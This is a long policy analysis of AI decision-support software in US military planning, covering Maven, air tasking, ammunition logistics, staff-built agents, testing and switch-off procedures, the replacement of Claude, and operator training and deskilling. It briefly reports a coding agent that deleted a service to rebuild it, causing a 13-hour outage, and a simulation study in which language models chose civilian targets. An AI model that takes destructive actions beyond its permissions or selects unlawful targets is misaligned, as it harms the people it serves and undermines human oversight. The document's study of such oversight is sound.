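| Choosing weapons | 48–18, shared with allocation | Collect data on weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers | The weapon and the detailed mission plan |
| Allocation | 48–18, shared with weapons | Schedule aircraft and weapons across all missions | Whether the schedule works and respects the priorities |
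| Orders | 18–12 | Fill in callsigns, frequencies and refuelling times, and prepare versions for allies | The final orders and what allies may see |

They expect software to help most with allocation, which resembles the problem parcel companies solve every day, with bases as warehouses, aircraft as vans and targets as addresses. They estimate that software could produce a schedule in minutes, and that the whole stage, including review, might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. The 12-to-18-hour figure comes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, though a 2024 manual shows much the same overall timeline.

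The projected time savings are smaller than the comparison with parcel companies suggests. If allocation took three hours and orders took one hour instead of six, the headquarters would save 14 to 20 hours, shortening its cycle to 52 to 58 hours. Compiling the target list might also go faster. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software is unlikely to choose weapons and plan individual missions reliably, so experienced people would still need time for that work.

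The flexibility that software adds may matter more than the hours it saves. The target list closes 36 hours before the missions begin, because a late addition means taking aircraft from other missions, which then need new escorts and tankers. One of the two researchers watched this frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a couple of dozen known targets became urgent and he had to wait three or four days to strike them. Software could work out the resulting changes to other missions and offer several revised plans. The planner would then check which missions lose aircraft under each plan and ask whether the commander, knowing this, still wants the swap.

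Unlike an air force, parcel companies also know where their vans and drivers are, and they don't come under fire. A schedule that uses every tanker is efficient only if they all fly. If each of ten tankers has a 95 percent chance of flying, all ten will fly on only about 60 percent of days. Planners would need to tell the software to keep some in reserve, or they would have to revise the schedule on the other 40 percent of days.

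### Ammunition

Faster targeting also means guns run out of ammunition sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven to forecast demand, track stocks, keep a draft order up to date and plan deliveries. They project that logisticians would review the draft and a commander would decide when to send it.

The plan is only as reliable as the stock reports it uses. Suppose a battery reports 400 shells, but the report is three hours old and the guns have been firing 50 an hour. The software calculates that the shells will last eight hours, but only 250 are left, enough for five. If the lorries arrive in six hours, the schedule looks adequate on the screen, but the guns will have no shells for an hour. A logistician will catch this by checking the age of the report or calling the battery, but not by checking only that the lorries arrive before the forecast shortage.

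### Language models in staff work

Unlike parcel-style schedulers, which calculate, language models write text, so they appeal to staffs that produce many documents. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would use them for narrow tasks, such as preparing a version of the air orders that allies are allowed to read. A planner can compare that version with the original line by line.

Staff colleges have tried much broader uses. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in which language models helped to wargame courses of action, which means playing through a plan move by move to find its weaknesses. Hauck reports in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (2026) that student staff groups at the college met in November 2025 to review and validate an AI's account of how the enemy would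 react. The college has also used models to play the role of the students' higher headquarters, according to *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) covers a separate test of Claude on Army staff processes, using unclassified material.

Software's prediction of how an enemy will react is harder to validate than its fuel calculations. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares such predictions to guessing an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors, where some uncertainty always remains. It adds that few combat models have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. A staff can still use predicted enemy reactions to test a plan, provided it asks for several, including the one it would least like to face, and doesn't treat the most fluently written one as a forecast.

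Praise for these exercises goes beyond what has been measured. Small Wars Journal (2026) says the DASH trials cut the time needed to decide the outcome of moves in a wargame, known as adjudication, from hours to minutes. That doesn't match the Air Force's accounts of the 2025 trials, in which the tools recommended weapons and drafted plans, tasks that people without the tools already did in minutes. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that the true effect of generative AI on human thinking and decisions is "unexplored". A college could start measuring this effect by giving two groups of students the same draft plan with ten planted errors, telling only one group that a language model wrote it, and counting the errors each group finds.

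How the team is organised probably matters too. Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model in several planning exercises, and a War on the Rocks article concluded that planning teams designed before generative AI will use it only marginally unless they reorganise. If six officers divide the work as before and one also runs the chatbot, that officer has to check drafts on the other five officers' subjects.

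Researchers are still working out how to evaluate plans written by software. COA-GPT, an experimental system, uses a language model to generate courses of action from excerpts of military doctrine. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, notes that COA-GPT's developers judged its plans by the outcome of simulated battles, not by whether the plans were correct under doctrine. If a simulation doesn't model fuel, a plan can win in it even if it would leave a real brigade stranded without fuel. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, criticises COA-GPT on broader grounds and warns against relying too much on numerical measures.

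*MA-Bench* grades plans against criteria written by experts and gives no credit for fluent prose. It weights errors by severity, and some errors disqualify a plan outright. This suits the work better than an average, because a plan that meets 19 of 20 criteria would score 95 percent, but a commander should reject it if it fails the requirement for enough fuel to return. The US Army War College has turned its oral exam into another benchmark, which covers course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. That benchmark is useful for judging whether a model can discuss strategy, but a model that does this well may still be poor at scheduling.

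Staff need to check generated plans against legal limits as well as fuel limits. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. These models are old and made the decisions themselves, with no planner or lawyer checking each draft, so the rates are weak evidence of what a headquarters would approve today. The differences between the models are more informative, because a staff that switches to another company's model may get plans that pose more or less risk to civilians, even if its instructions stay the same.

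### What is known about China

Public evidence on Chinese planning software is thin and mostly shows what the military wanted to buy. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues cite two examples from a 2021 study. One is a request by the People's Liberation Army for software to support decisions by battalion and company commanders and to help people work with machines. The other is a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System" for commanders, offered by the Chinese firm StarSee. The examples show interest at surprisingly low levels of command, since a military company has only about 100 soldiers. They don't show whether any unit used the software, how well it worked or who checked its plans.

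American planners may fill that gap with software of their own. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the department would use the same planning tools for the American and enemy sides in wargames (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He added that adversaries may think differently and that the games need to allow for it. If one tool drafts both the American plan and the Chinese reply, a constraint missing from the first will probably be missing from the second, and the wargame won't reveal the omission.

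## Maintaining, testing and correcting the system

When planning software assigns a missile to a pilot who isn't qualified to fire it, a phone call to the squadron can fix that day's plan, but the software will repeat the mistake the next day unless someone corrects the squadron's data. Service members, civilian officials and contractors share this kind of work, which exists only because of the software. A fault can last a long time if each group assumes that another is dealing with it.

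### Unit records become combat data

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle to extending the software beyond targeting is getting information about a force's own units. Much of this information sits in slides, local spreadsheets, notebooks and people's heads, and at nearly every command they contacted, someone joked that Microsoft Office was the primary weapon system. Writing the software is less difficult, since parcel companies already run programs of similar size.

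Planners need a unit's equipment records to answer last-minute questions, such as which missiles are in a ship's working launch cells when half the cells have failed, or whether there are spare fuel tanks for certain aircraft. Somebody in the unit usually knows, but the unit treats these records as local administration. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that they are now warfighting information.

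Decision support software changes the job of whoever maintains the data it uses. A squadron clerk might have updated the list of pilots every Friday and answered questions by phone, including what the list meant by "available." If software reads the list all day, the clerk has to enter each change at once and use terms the same way other squadrons do. Suppose one squadron counts pilots as "available" if they aren't on leave, and another only if they are also rested and qualified. Both lists are accurate by their own definitions, but software that combines them will plan missions for pilots who can't fly them.

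Clerks do the extra record-keeping, while planners at headquarters get most of the benefit. Units also hesitate to share data because outsiders might misread it or find errors in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call these concerns reasonable, but they want record keepers to help design how the software uses the data rather than withhold it. That will be difficult in units whose commanders punish clerks for errors that headquarters finds.

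Orders alone haven't solved the problem. Twenty years ago the Pentagon promised common data standards in a review. The military has since become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of its units, but has made little progress with data on ammunition stocks, lorry drivers or pilots' qualifications. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to maintain catalogues of their data, and told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to enforce this. A planner can learn from a catalogue that a list of pilots exists, but not whether it is up to date. Unless someone in the squadron is responsible for updating the list, the software will keep using old entries.

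### Labels, thresholds and access

Image-recognition software needs labelled examples, and in the United States contractors do much of the labelling. In September 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced a tender for this work worth more than $700 million. Analysts also add examples when they correct detections. Contractors and analysts need a shared written rule for doubtful cases, such as whether a burnt-out launcher still counts as a launcher. Without one, the software learns from contradictory labels.

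Bad labels also make tests unreliable. If 5 percent of the answers in a yes-or-no test are wrong, perfect software will score only 95 percent, and developers trying to raise the score may train it to repeat the labellers' mistakes. A supervisor can check for labelling errors by having two people label the same few hundred pictures and comparing the results.

Someone must also set the confidence threshold above which the system shows a detection. Contractors build the controls, but the headquarters should choose the threshold because it depends on how many false alarms the analysts can handle and how dangerous a missed launcher would be. If nobody is responsible for it, a setting from last year's exercise may still apply in a war. If an engineer raises the threshold overnight without telling the analysts and the number of detections shown falls from 288 to 150, they may conclude that the enemy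 has moved.

Probasco describes how the Maven Smart System can restrict data and change the display according to a user's role or clearance, which helped NATO members join an exercise in 2023. An administrator also has to keep those roles current. Otherwise, an officer who has left the targeting cell can still nominate targets, and the replacement may borrow a colleague's account, so the log records the wrong name.

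### Soldiers beside engineers

The XVIII Airborne Corps solved several of these problems by putting soldiers and company engineers in the same room. It timed the 90-day development cycle to match its exercises, so each exercise tested the latest changes. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps's "AI fires officer", could give the engineers goals instead of fixed requirements and change how the unit worked along with the software.

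A contractor, ECS Federal, managed the other suppliers and used soldiers' feedback to bring in companies with better algorithms and drop others. The Army Research Laboratory handled the main contracts. Soldiers who saw accuracy fall could therefore show an engineer the problem, and the supplier could be replaced if the engineer couldn't fix it.

This is a good way to find faults that users can see. Soldiers are less likely to notice a target that the software never marked, so evaluators also need to know where the practice targets are. The arrangement would be hard to copy across a force with more than 100,000 Maven users, most of whom will never sit beside an engineer. It also relied on unusual people such as O'Callaghan, one of the leaders Probasco calls "trilingual" because they understand military operations, AI and government contracting.

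### Testing and switching off

After developers test an algorithm, military evaluators should test it again with pictures that the developers haven't seen. A small sample can mislead. For example, an algorithm that gets 90 of 100 pictures right could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 96 percent accurate on similar pictures. If no one in the military is responsible for this test, staff have only the developers' figure, and they may get their first independent result during a war.

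Software can become less accurate after it passes testing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that armed forces generally lack tools that automatically detect AI failures or warn users when an output is more likely to be wrong. In the corps's exercises, soldiers had to watch for these problems themselves.

A daily sample would catch a sudden drop in accuracy more reliably. Suppose an analyst rechecks 50 random detections every day, and 45 are normally right. A day with 41 or fewer right will occur by chance about once every 17 days, so the analyst should check a larger sample before concluding that something has changed. A day with only 35 right almost certainly means that something has changed. A contractor can run this check, but the headquarters should choose the sample, since the contractor has an interest in a good score.

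Recording an error helps only if the report reaches somebody who can correct it. The analyst who reportedly noticed changes at the Minab school in 2019 recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. To reproduce a software fault, an engineer needs the exact input, the output, the right answer and the software version. Soldiers in the exercises could tell the engineer directly, but in a large force, five headquarters may each see the same fault once and dismiss it as a fluke unless one office collects their reports.

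Soldiers in the exercises also switched off algorithms that had become inaccurate. That's harder in a war, when a sergeant on the night shift may spot the problem while the commander is asking for more targets. The headquarters should agree on an accuracy limit beforehand. With the sample above, the shift leader could suspend the tool whenever fewer than 38 of the 50 detections were right, which would happen by chance only about one day in 1,000. Evaluators would decide when to turn it back on. If it's unclear who can suspend a tool, staff will probably keep using it while they find out.

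### Assistants built by their users

Since March 2026, ordinary staff have also been able to build AI tools themselves. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced that all 3 million personnel could create AI assistants, or "agents", without coding and share them with their teams. Agent Designer runs on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that is separate from Maven. Users describe a task in plain language, and the software builds an agent to do it. The task might be drafting a report on the lessons of an exercise.

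Staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). They used these agents 1.1 million times, an average of about 11 times each. Use varies widely between agents, since thousands of people may use a popular one every week while another gets a single try. A fault in the popular one matters much more. The platform as a whole had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).

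Whoever builds an agent becomes its developer and often its only tester, and few people will thoroughly test a tool they built in ten minutes. Suppose a supply sergeant builds an agent that reads unit reports and lists overdue repairs. A reasonable test would use 30 old reports for which the sergeant already knows the answers, including one with no overdue repairs, one with a missing page and one that lists the same vehicle twice. The sergeant would have to repeat the test after changing the instructions and whenever the platform's model changed.

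A central team couldn't test the agents for their users. If 50 testers divided up the 103,000 agents and spent one hour on each, they would each need about a year. Robert Malpass, a senior official in the Chief Digital and AI Office, praised the department's testers for their work on the safety and reliability of AI workflows. Another official pointed to the platform's formal authorisation, but that covers information security, so it doesn't assure users that an agent's list of repairs is complete.

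Users are supposed to review what the agents draft. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes an official who told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report to Congress. A week later, the team called it the best report it had written in five years. That may well be true, but the team was judging its own work, and a better-written report can still contain a wrong figure.

For now, the damage an agent can do is limited because it mostly produces drafts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one official complained in September of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil or use it inside an email inbox. Since colleagues had built thousands of agents by then, the official presumably meant agents that can act in other programs. The restriction slows work. The official claimed to do four hours of government-computer work in 20 minutes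 at home with Claude. But the restriction is also a useful safeguard. According to Breaking Defense, an Amazon coding agent reportedly deleted a service to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. If the Pentagon lets agents act in other programs, testers will have to check the agents' actions as well as their drafts.

Military personnel change posts often, so many agents will remain in use after their builders leave the unit. The sergeant's successor may use the repair list every morning without knowing that it leaves out trailers. The platform could require every shared agent to have a named owner and switch off the agent if that person leaves without handing it over.

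### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's models shows how much work depends on a single component. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that on 27 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider. According to Fortune (2026), Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised in classified settings, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said its leaders had been startled to realise they might depend so heavily on one supplier without an alternative.

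Installing another model is easier than rebuilding and recertifying the system around it. A source close to Palantir called installation "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows (the automated steps around the model) and had to rebuild parts of the platform. A March 2026 Reuters report in Air Force Times described staff who had gone back to searching data in Excel and developers who stood to lose the agents they had built. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

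The change went faster than that. Michael said on 10 September that Maven had moved to other models "months ago" and that about 90 percent of the classified work had too. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of BBC reporting, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, more than a month after the deadline. The contractor may have been too pessimistic, or the Pentagon may have shortened the usual checks. Michael gave no test results that would settle this.

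A new language model doesn't require the same tests everywhere:

| Part of the system | What may change | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Image detections | Nothing, if separate software produces them | Whether the new model reports them correctly |
| Summaries and answers | Which facts the model omits or gets wrong | Old questions with known answers, several times each |
| Prompts and workflows | The format of an answer that the next program needs | The whole sequence, including cases with missing data |
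| Versions for allies | Which secrets remain in the text | Documents with planted secrets |
| Code that Claude wrote | Nothing at first | Every later change that engineers make with a new tool |
| Staff-built agents | How the model follows their instructions | Each owner's original test cases |
| Security | Where data goes and who can reach it | The security review |

Some delays come from security testing. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August after months of testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

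User opinions are a poor substitute for the other tests. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. In March, an IT contractor complained to Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, since a fast model can be inconsistent, and Grok may also have improved by September. An evaluator could test Grok's consistency by asking it 200 questions five times each. Checking the 1,000 answers at two minutes each would take about 33 hours.

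Users' habits are harder to replace. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the West Point study, told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of automation bias early in the transition. People learn by trial and error which of a model's outputs need a second look. After a switch, they still look for Claude's mistakes, but the new model makes different ones. The most experienced users have the most habits to unlearn because they had built the most customised workflows.

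A more accurate model can produce worse results at first, while users are still checking for the old model's mistakes. Suppose the old model made ten mistakes in 100 summaries, eight of them wrong dates. Its users learned to check every date, so only two mistakes got through. The new model makes six mistakes, but five are wrong place names. Users who still check only the dates will miss all five. Before the switch, a headquarters could run both models on the same documents for a few weeks and tell users how the models' errors differ.

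Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake, and people who build applications in Maven can now choose among several. This protects the Pentagon against losing a supplier but requires more testing. If the Pentagon uses four models and each changes every two months, repeating the 33-hour test above after every change would take about 800 hours a year for a single set of questions. A headquarters that doesn't retest after a change won't know whether its earlier results still apply.

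It should also keep its old Claude tests, because Claude could still return. In August a federal judge found one of the two legal designations against Anthropic unlawful, but an appeals court upheld the other 2–1 on 25 September, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company was considering a further challenge.

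### Who gets the job

The US Army established 49B, an officer specialty in AI and machine learning, on 31 October 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2025). Officers with a few years of service could apply in January and February 2026, and those selected were due to change specialty by 1 October. A spokesperson did not give a target number. The officers will receive graduate-level training and hands-on experience, according to the Association of the United States Army's *Army Creates New AI, Machine Learning Career Path*. Many may therefore not reach a headquarters for some time. The Army was also considering opening the field to warrant officers, who are technical specialists and often stay in one line of work for longer.

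Two other Army initiatives are easy to confuse with this one. *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026) describes technicians who will advise commanders on autonomous systems such as drones, so their job isn't to maintain targeting databases. Detachment 201 brings technology executives into the Army as part-time officers. It began with four in 2025, including Palantir's Shyam Sankar, and added three in June 2026 (Sampson, 2026, *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*). Seven advisers can't run daily checks in every headquarters, and an executive whose company sells the software shouldn't judge whether it has failed.

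The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, require its major organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer has a duty to ask whether the testing has happened, but will rarely be present when a tool starts making errors, such as mislabelling lorries.

CSET's proposals would place the people who test and oversee AI tools closer to those who use them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want data and evaluation teams at the 11 combatant commands, which would take only 66 people if each team had six. CSET has also proposed a responsible AI officer in each unit, which could mean hundreds of posts in the Army alone if every battalion counted as a unit. The teams seem the better place to start, because good testing takes skills that few battalions have. Each unit would still need a named person, perhaps with other duties, who knows whom to call and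 has the authority to switch the tool off.

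## Training operators and preserving manual skills

The person authorised to switch off a faulty tool depends on ordinary users to notice the fault. Writing for The Washington Institute, Patricia Brennan argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. CSET wants operators in lethal operations to pass a role-specific exam and units to renew their certification regularly. The exam needs to test whether operators know when to question the software, as well as how to use it, because an officer who knows every function in Maven can still accept a seven-year-old record.

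### Five abilities an examiner can observe

| The user must be able to | Exercise | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the tool's tests covered | The examiner asks which objects, terrain and weather the tests included | The answer matches the test report and names a use that the tests left out |
| Recognise conditions outside that range | Halfway through, the pictures change from dry farmland to snow | The user reports the change and checks detections more closely |
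| Check an output against another source | A file holds three records that all repeat one informant | The user opens an image or report that the recommendation didn't draw on |
| Refuse an output | An instructor playing the commander demands a target that nobody can verify | The user says no and explains why |
| Continue without the tool | The examiner disconnects the software for four hours | The user keeps working from maps, radio and saved lists, and handles the most urgent targets first |

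Some of these exercises are easy to run badly. A candidate asked about the tool's tests shouldn't pass by answering "It's about 90 percent accurate," because that leaves out what the software was tested on. The examiner can't mark the answer without a test report, so the exercise can also usefully show that the headquarters doesn't have one. The snow exercise needs some sessions in which nothing changes, because otherwise a candidate who raises the alarm every time will pass.

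The ability to refuse a target is the hardest to test because candidates risk nothing by saying no in an exercise. Instructors can make the test harder by complaining that the target is about to escape, and by sometimes demanding a target that the evidence does support. Some officers will recognize a doubtful target but not tell a colonel. Training can't fix this if the unit's rules are wrong. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with senior officers.

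### Scoring 100 recommendations

Suppose each candidate reviews 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and each file contains enough evidence to tell whether its recommendation is right. The examiner should count the wrong recommendations a candidate accepts separately from the right ones they reject.

| Candidate | Wrong ones accepted, out of 10 | Right ones rejected, out of 90 | Total correct |
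|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Checks a few files | 5 | 5 | 90% |
| Checks carefully | 2 | 12 | 86% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 90 | 10% |

The careful officer has lower total accuracy than one who accepts every recommendation without opening a file. Because 90 of the software's 100 recommendations are right, accepting them all scores 90 percent. If only one were wrong, accepting them all would score 99 percent.

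A better pass mark limits both errors, for example by allowing a trainee to accept at most two wrong recommendations and reject at most 15 right ones. The limits should depend on the job. Accepting a wrong recommendation is usually the worse error when the decision is whether to strike a building, but aircrew who reject a correct missile warning could be killed.

Ten wrong recommendations are too few for a final judgment of an officer. If accepting three or more of them means failing, an officer who catches 80 percent of mistakes in the long run would fail about a third of the time, and one who catches only half would pass about once in 18 attempts. Combining the results of four or five exercises would distinguish these officers much better.

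Candidates also check recommendations more carefully in an exam than on an ordinary shift. A supervisor can get a better picture of normal behaviour by planting a few wrong recommendations, unannounced, in routine exercises. This should never be done on the live system, where a false target could reach a gun crew.

### What soldiers learn now

West Point teaches AI to all its cadets, whatever they study. Kahn and colleagues describe a programme that starts with basic concepts and moves on to applied work, including how to work with AI tools responsibly. Only 33 of the 236 cadets in their survey (14 percent) answered both questions about AI correctly, though that is far better than the public did in the earlier survey.

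Courses for Maven users are much shorter. In March, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) reported that instructors were developing a standard eight-hour course for operators. By June the course was six hours long, according to the Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026). The centre also offers a two-hour overview for senior leaders and a 40-hour course for soldiers who build displays and small applications. *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (U.S. Army) describes instructors who took the builders' course in May and were expected to teach the subject at their home bases.

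Soldiers who build displays get nearly seven times as much teaching as those who use them. Building is harder to learn, which partly justifies the difference, but the six-hour operator course leaves little room for practice in catching mistakes. At two minutes each, reviewing 100 recommendations would take three hours and 20 minutes, more than half the course. When the 166th Regional Support Group took the operator course in Puerto Rico, the training concentrated on maps and layers of data.

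USAREUR-AF's *Course Syllabus* (2026) sets aside 45 minutes for AI tools, including the limits of their output, but its final exercise doesn't test whether trainees can judge if an AI answer is correct. The six tasks include filtering a table, exporting a file and, more usefully, finding out when somebody last updated the data. The syllabus is a draft that bears the name of the US Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa but is marked unofficial, so it isn't evidence of what the Army actually teaches.

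Mike Clowser, who leads the centre's Maven training plan, told Stenson that the Army was fielding Maven so fast that it had to deliver training as quickly as possible. The 166th's 12 trainees finished on 6 June, and their exercise began the next day. They copied displays from the unit they were due to replace, which put them months ahead of schedule, but copying can carry over a wrong filter that only the previous unit knew about.

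Neither Stenson nor the centre mentions a rule that soldiers must pass a test before they use Maven for targeting, so the existing courses may not be a licence in the way a pilot's qualification is.

### Plans and promises

As of March, the Army's staff college planned to add Maven to the core curriculum for mid-career officers so that graduates would know the systems their next units use. The training would reach officers who will supervise targeting cells, but learning to operate Maven won't by itself teach them when to overrule it.

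The Department of the Air Force (2026) published a strategy in April for teaching all personnel basic AI literacy, followed by tiers of certification up to managing AI agents. The department wants personnel to be able to evaluate AI applications as well as use them, and wants supervisors to include AI skills in job descriptions and performance reviews. An implementation plan was to follow. In May the service was finalising the basic training but had not disclosed a start date, according to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force launches AI training program for all airmen* (2026).

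The same strategy calls for testers to produce enough evidence for a quick decision to field a tool, instead of an "exhaustive checklist". Faster testing may be worth the risk for a tool that drafts reports. But it leaves more faults for users to find, so the training should come before faster fielding, or at least alongside it.

Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, describes a proposal by the think tank RAND for "stackable" certificates, short qualifications that people can add to over time. These would suit software that changes every few months better than one long course at the start of a career. The certificates would still need to expire, because passing a test on an older model is weak evidence that someone can spot the mistakes of its replacement.

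Using AI agents also requires deciding what software may do by itself. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. A planning agent, for example, might be allowed to read fuel records and draft an order but not send it. To test operators, an examiner could have the agent request access to a second database halfway through a task and see whether the operator asks why it needs access before agreeing.

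A commentary in War on the Rocks recommends that the Air Force teach operators to expect surprising behaviour from agents and judge it on its merits. The advice concerns uncrewed aircraft, where an unexpected manoeuvre may be a good one. It also suits unusual plans that a planner has time to examine. It works badly when an agent has already sent an order, so operators need to stop unauthorised actions before judging their merits.

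The main international commitment is the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States developed. States that endorse it say they should train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its capabilities and limits, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Including people who approve its use extends the commitment to commanders as well as operators. The declaration isn't legally binding, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, and Kahn and colleagues put the number at nearly 60 a year later. The training clause sets no minimum hours and requires no exam, so a state could claim to meet it with a two-hour briefing.

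### Skills that people stop practising

Checking a machine's analysis takes experience that people once gained by doing the analysis themselves. An analyst who has searched thousands of images knows how a fuel lorry differs from a launcher, and what an ordinary road looks like at harvest time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automation leaves people to deal with the unusual cases but takes away the practice that would prepare them. She pointed out that the first operators of an automated system still have skills they learned by doing the work manually, but their successors may not. A headquarters could therefore get good results for years before the problem appears.

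Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a tool) and deskilling (losing an ability through lack of use). They give no measurements from military units, and the best evidence comes from civilian fields.

The closest parallel to imagery analysis comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible growths in live video of the bowel. In examinations done without the software, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The two periods involved different patients, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop, but the drop appeared within months among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations.

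In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, even among those who seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display and recognising a failed instrument. If targeting staff are similar, they may still plot a coordinate correctly after a year of using Maven but struggle to track the whole battle mentally.

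In 1998, a broader review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled the results of 53 papers on skill loss and found a similar pattern. After more than a year without practice, the average person did worse than about 92 percent of people had done right after training. Mental skills faded more than physical ones.

New analysts, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with maths practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without one, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without chatbots. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Maths practice is very different from targeting, but the result is a good reason to let trainees search an image before they see the software's boxes.

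Offloading doesn't always prevent learning. In experiments by Sandra Grinschgl and colleagues in 2021, volunteers copied patterns on a screen. When looking back at the original was easy, they worked faster but remembered less. But volunteers who had to look back constantly, and knew that a memory test was coming, remembered almost as much as the others. A regular exam without the software might therefore change how analysts use it the rest of the year.

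None of these studies tested targeting staff. They make it likely that unused analytical skills fade, but they can't show how fast this happens to someone who checks detections every day. Checking gives that person practice in recognising a launcher, but much less in finding one that nobody has marked.

### Did the routine work teach anything?

Before AI decision support, much of the work taught people very little about targets. Copying coordinates between eight systems, for example, did not help them recognise a launcher. Drew Cukor estimated that analysis took only 3 percent of working time, so a trainee might learn more from an afternoon of good instruction than from weeks on the job.

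Simulators also give analysts quick feedback. An analyst who labels a vehicle in real video may never find out whether the label was right. In a simulator, they can label 50 old images of launchers and lorries and learn the correct answer seconds after each one. The images can include snow, wrecks and decoys that might not appear on a real shift for months.

Nursing provides unusually strong evidence that simulation can replace some routine work in training. In a trial published in 2014 by the American body that represents state nursing boards, ten nursing programmes replaced up to half of students' hours in hospitals and clinics with simulation. By the end of their programmes, students did about equally well whether simulation had replaced a tenth of those hours or half. But all the students still spent at least half the time with real patients, and their instructors had special training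 in simulation, so the trial doesn't support replacing all routine work.

Routine work also showed analysts a lot of ordinary activity. A simulator built around launchers teaches analysts what launchers look like, but someone who has watched a village for 200 hours knows that the queue outside a building forms every weekday. Armed forces can safely give up the copying, but they should be more careful about giving up the long hours of watching.

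### Practice and what it costs

The next table uses invented schedules for a person who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year.

| Remedy | Hours per person a year | Share of working time | What it preserves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching images without the software's boxes, one hour a week | 48 | 2.5% | Finding and recognising objects |
| Simulator training, four hours a month | 48 | 2.5% | Handling rare and misleading cases |
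| An eight-hour drill without the system, every three months | 32 | 1.7% | Working together by hand |
| Rotation to a team that analyses by hand, one month a year | 160 | 8.3% | Broad experience and knowledge of other sources |

The weekly hour of manual searching gives the most benefit for the time it takes, because analysts can work on real images from that day and may find useful intelligence that the software missed. A separate drill is needed to test whether the cell can still pass a target from one person to the next without a shared screen. Four drills a year are probably too few to maintain each analyst's skill at searching images.

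Rotation costs the most and takes people away just as they have learned the current software. It makes more sense for a few future instructors than for everyone.

The first three remedies together take 128 hours a year, or 6.7 percent of working time. A cell of 20 would need one or two extra people to keep up its output. That is a small addition if the software has replaced even a few dozen staff. A commander sees lost output within the week, but lost skill may not show for years, so practice hours are likely to be cut in a busy month unless the unit has to report them.

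### Drills without the system

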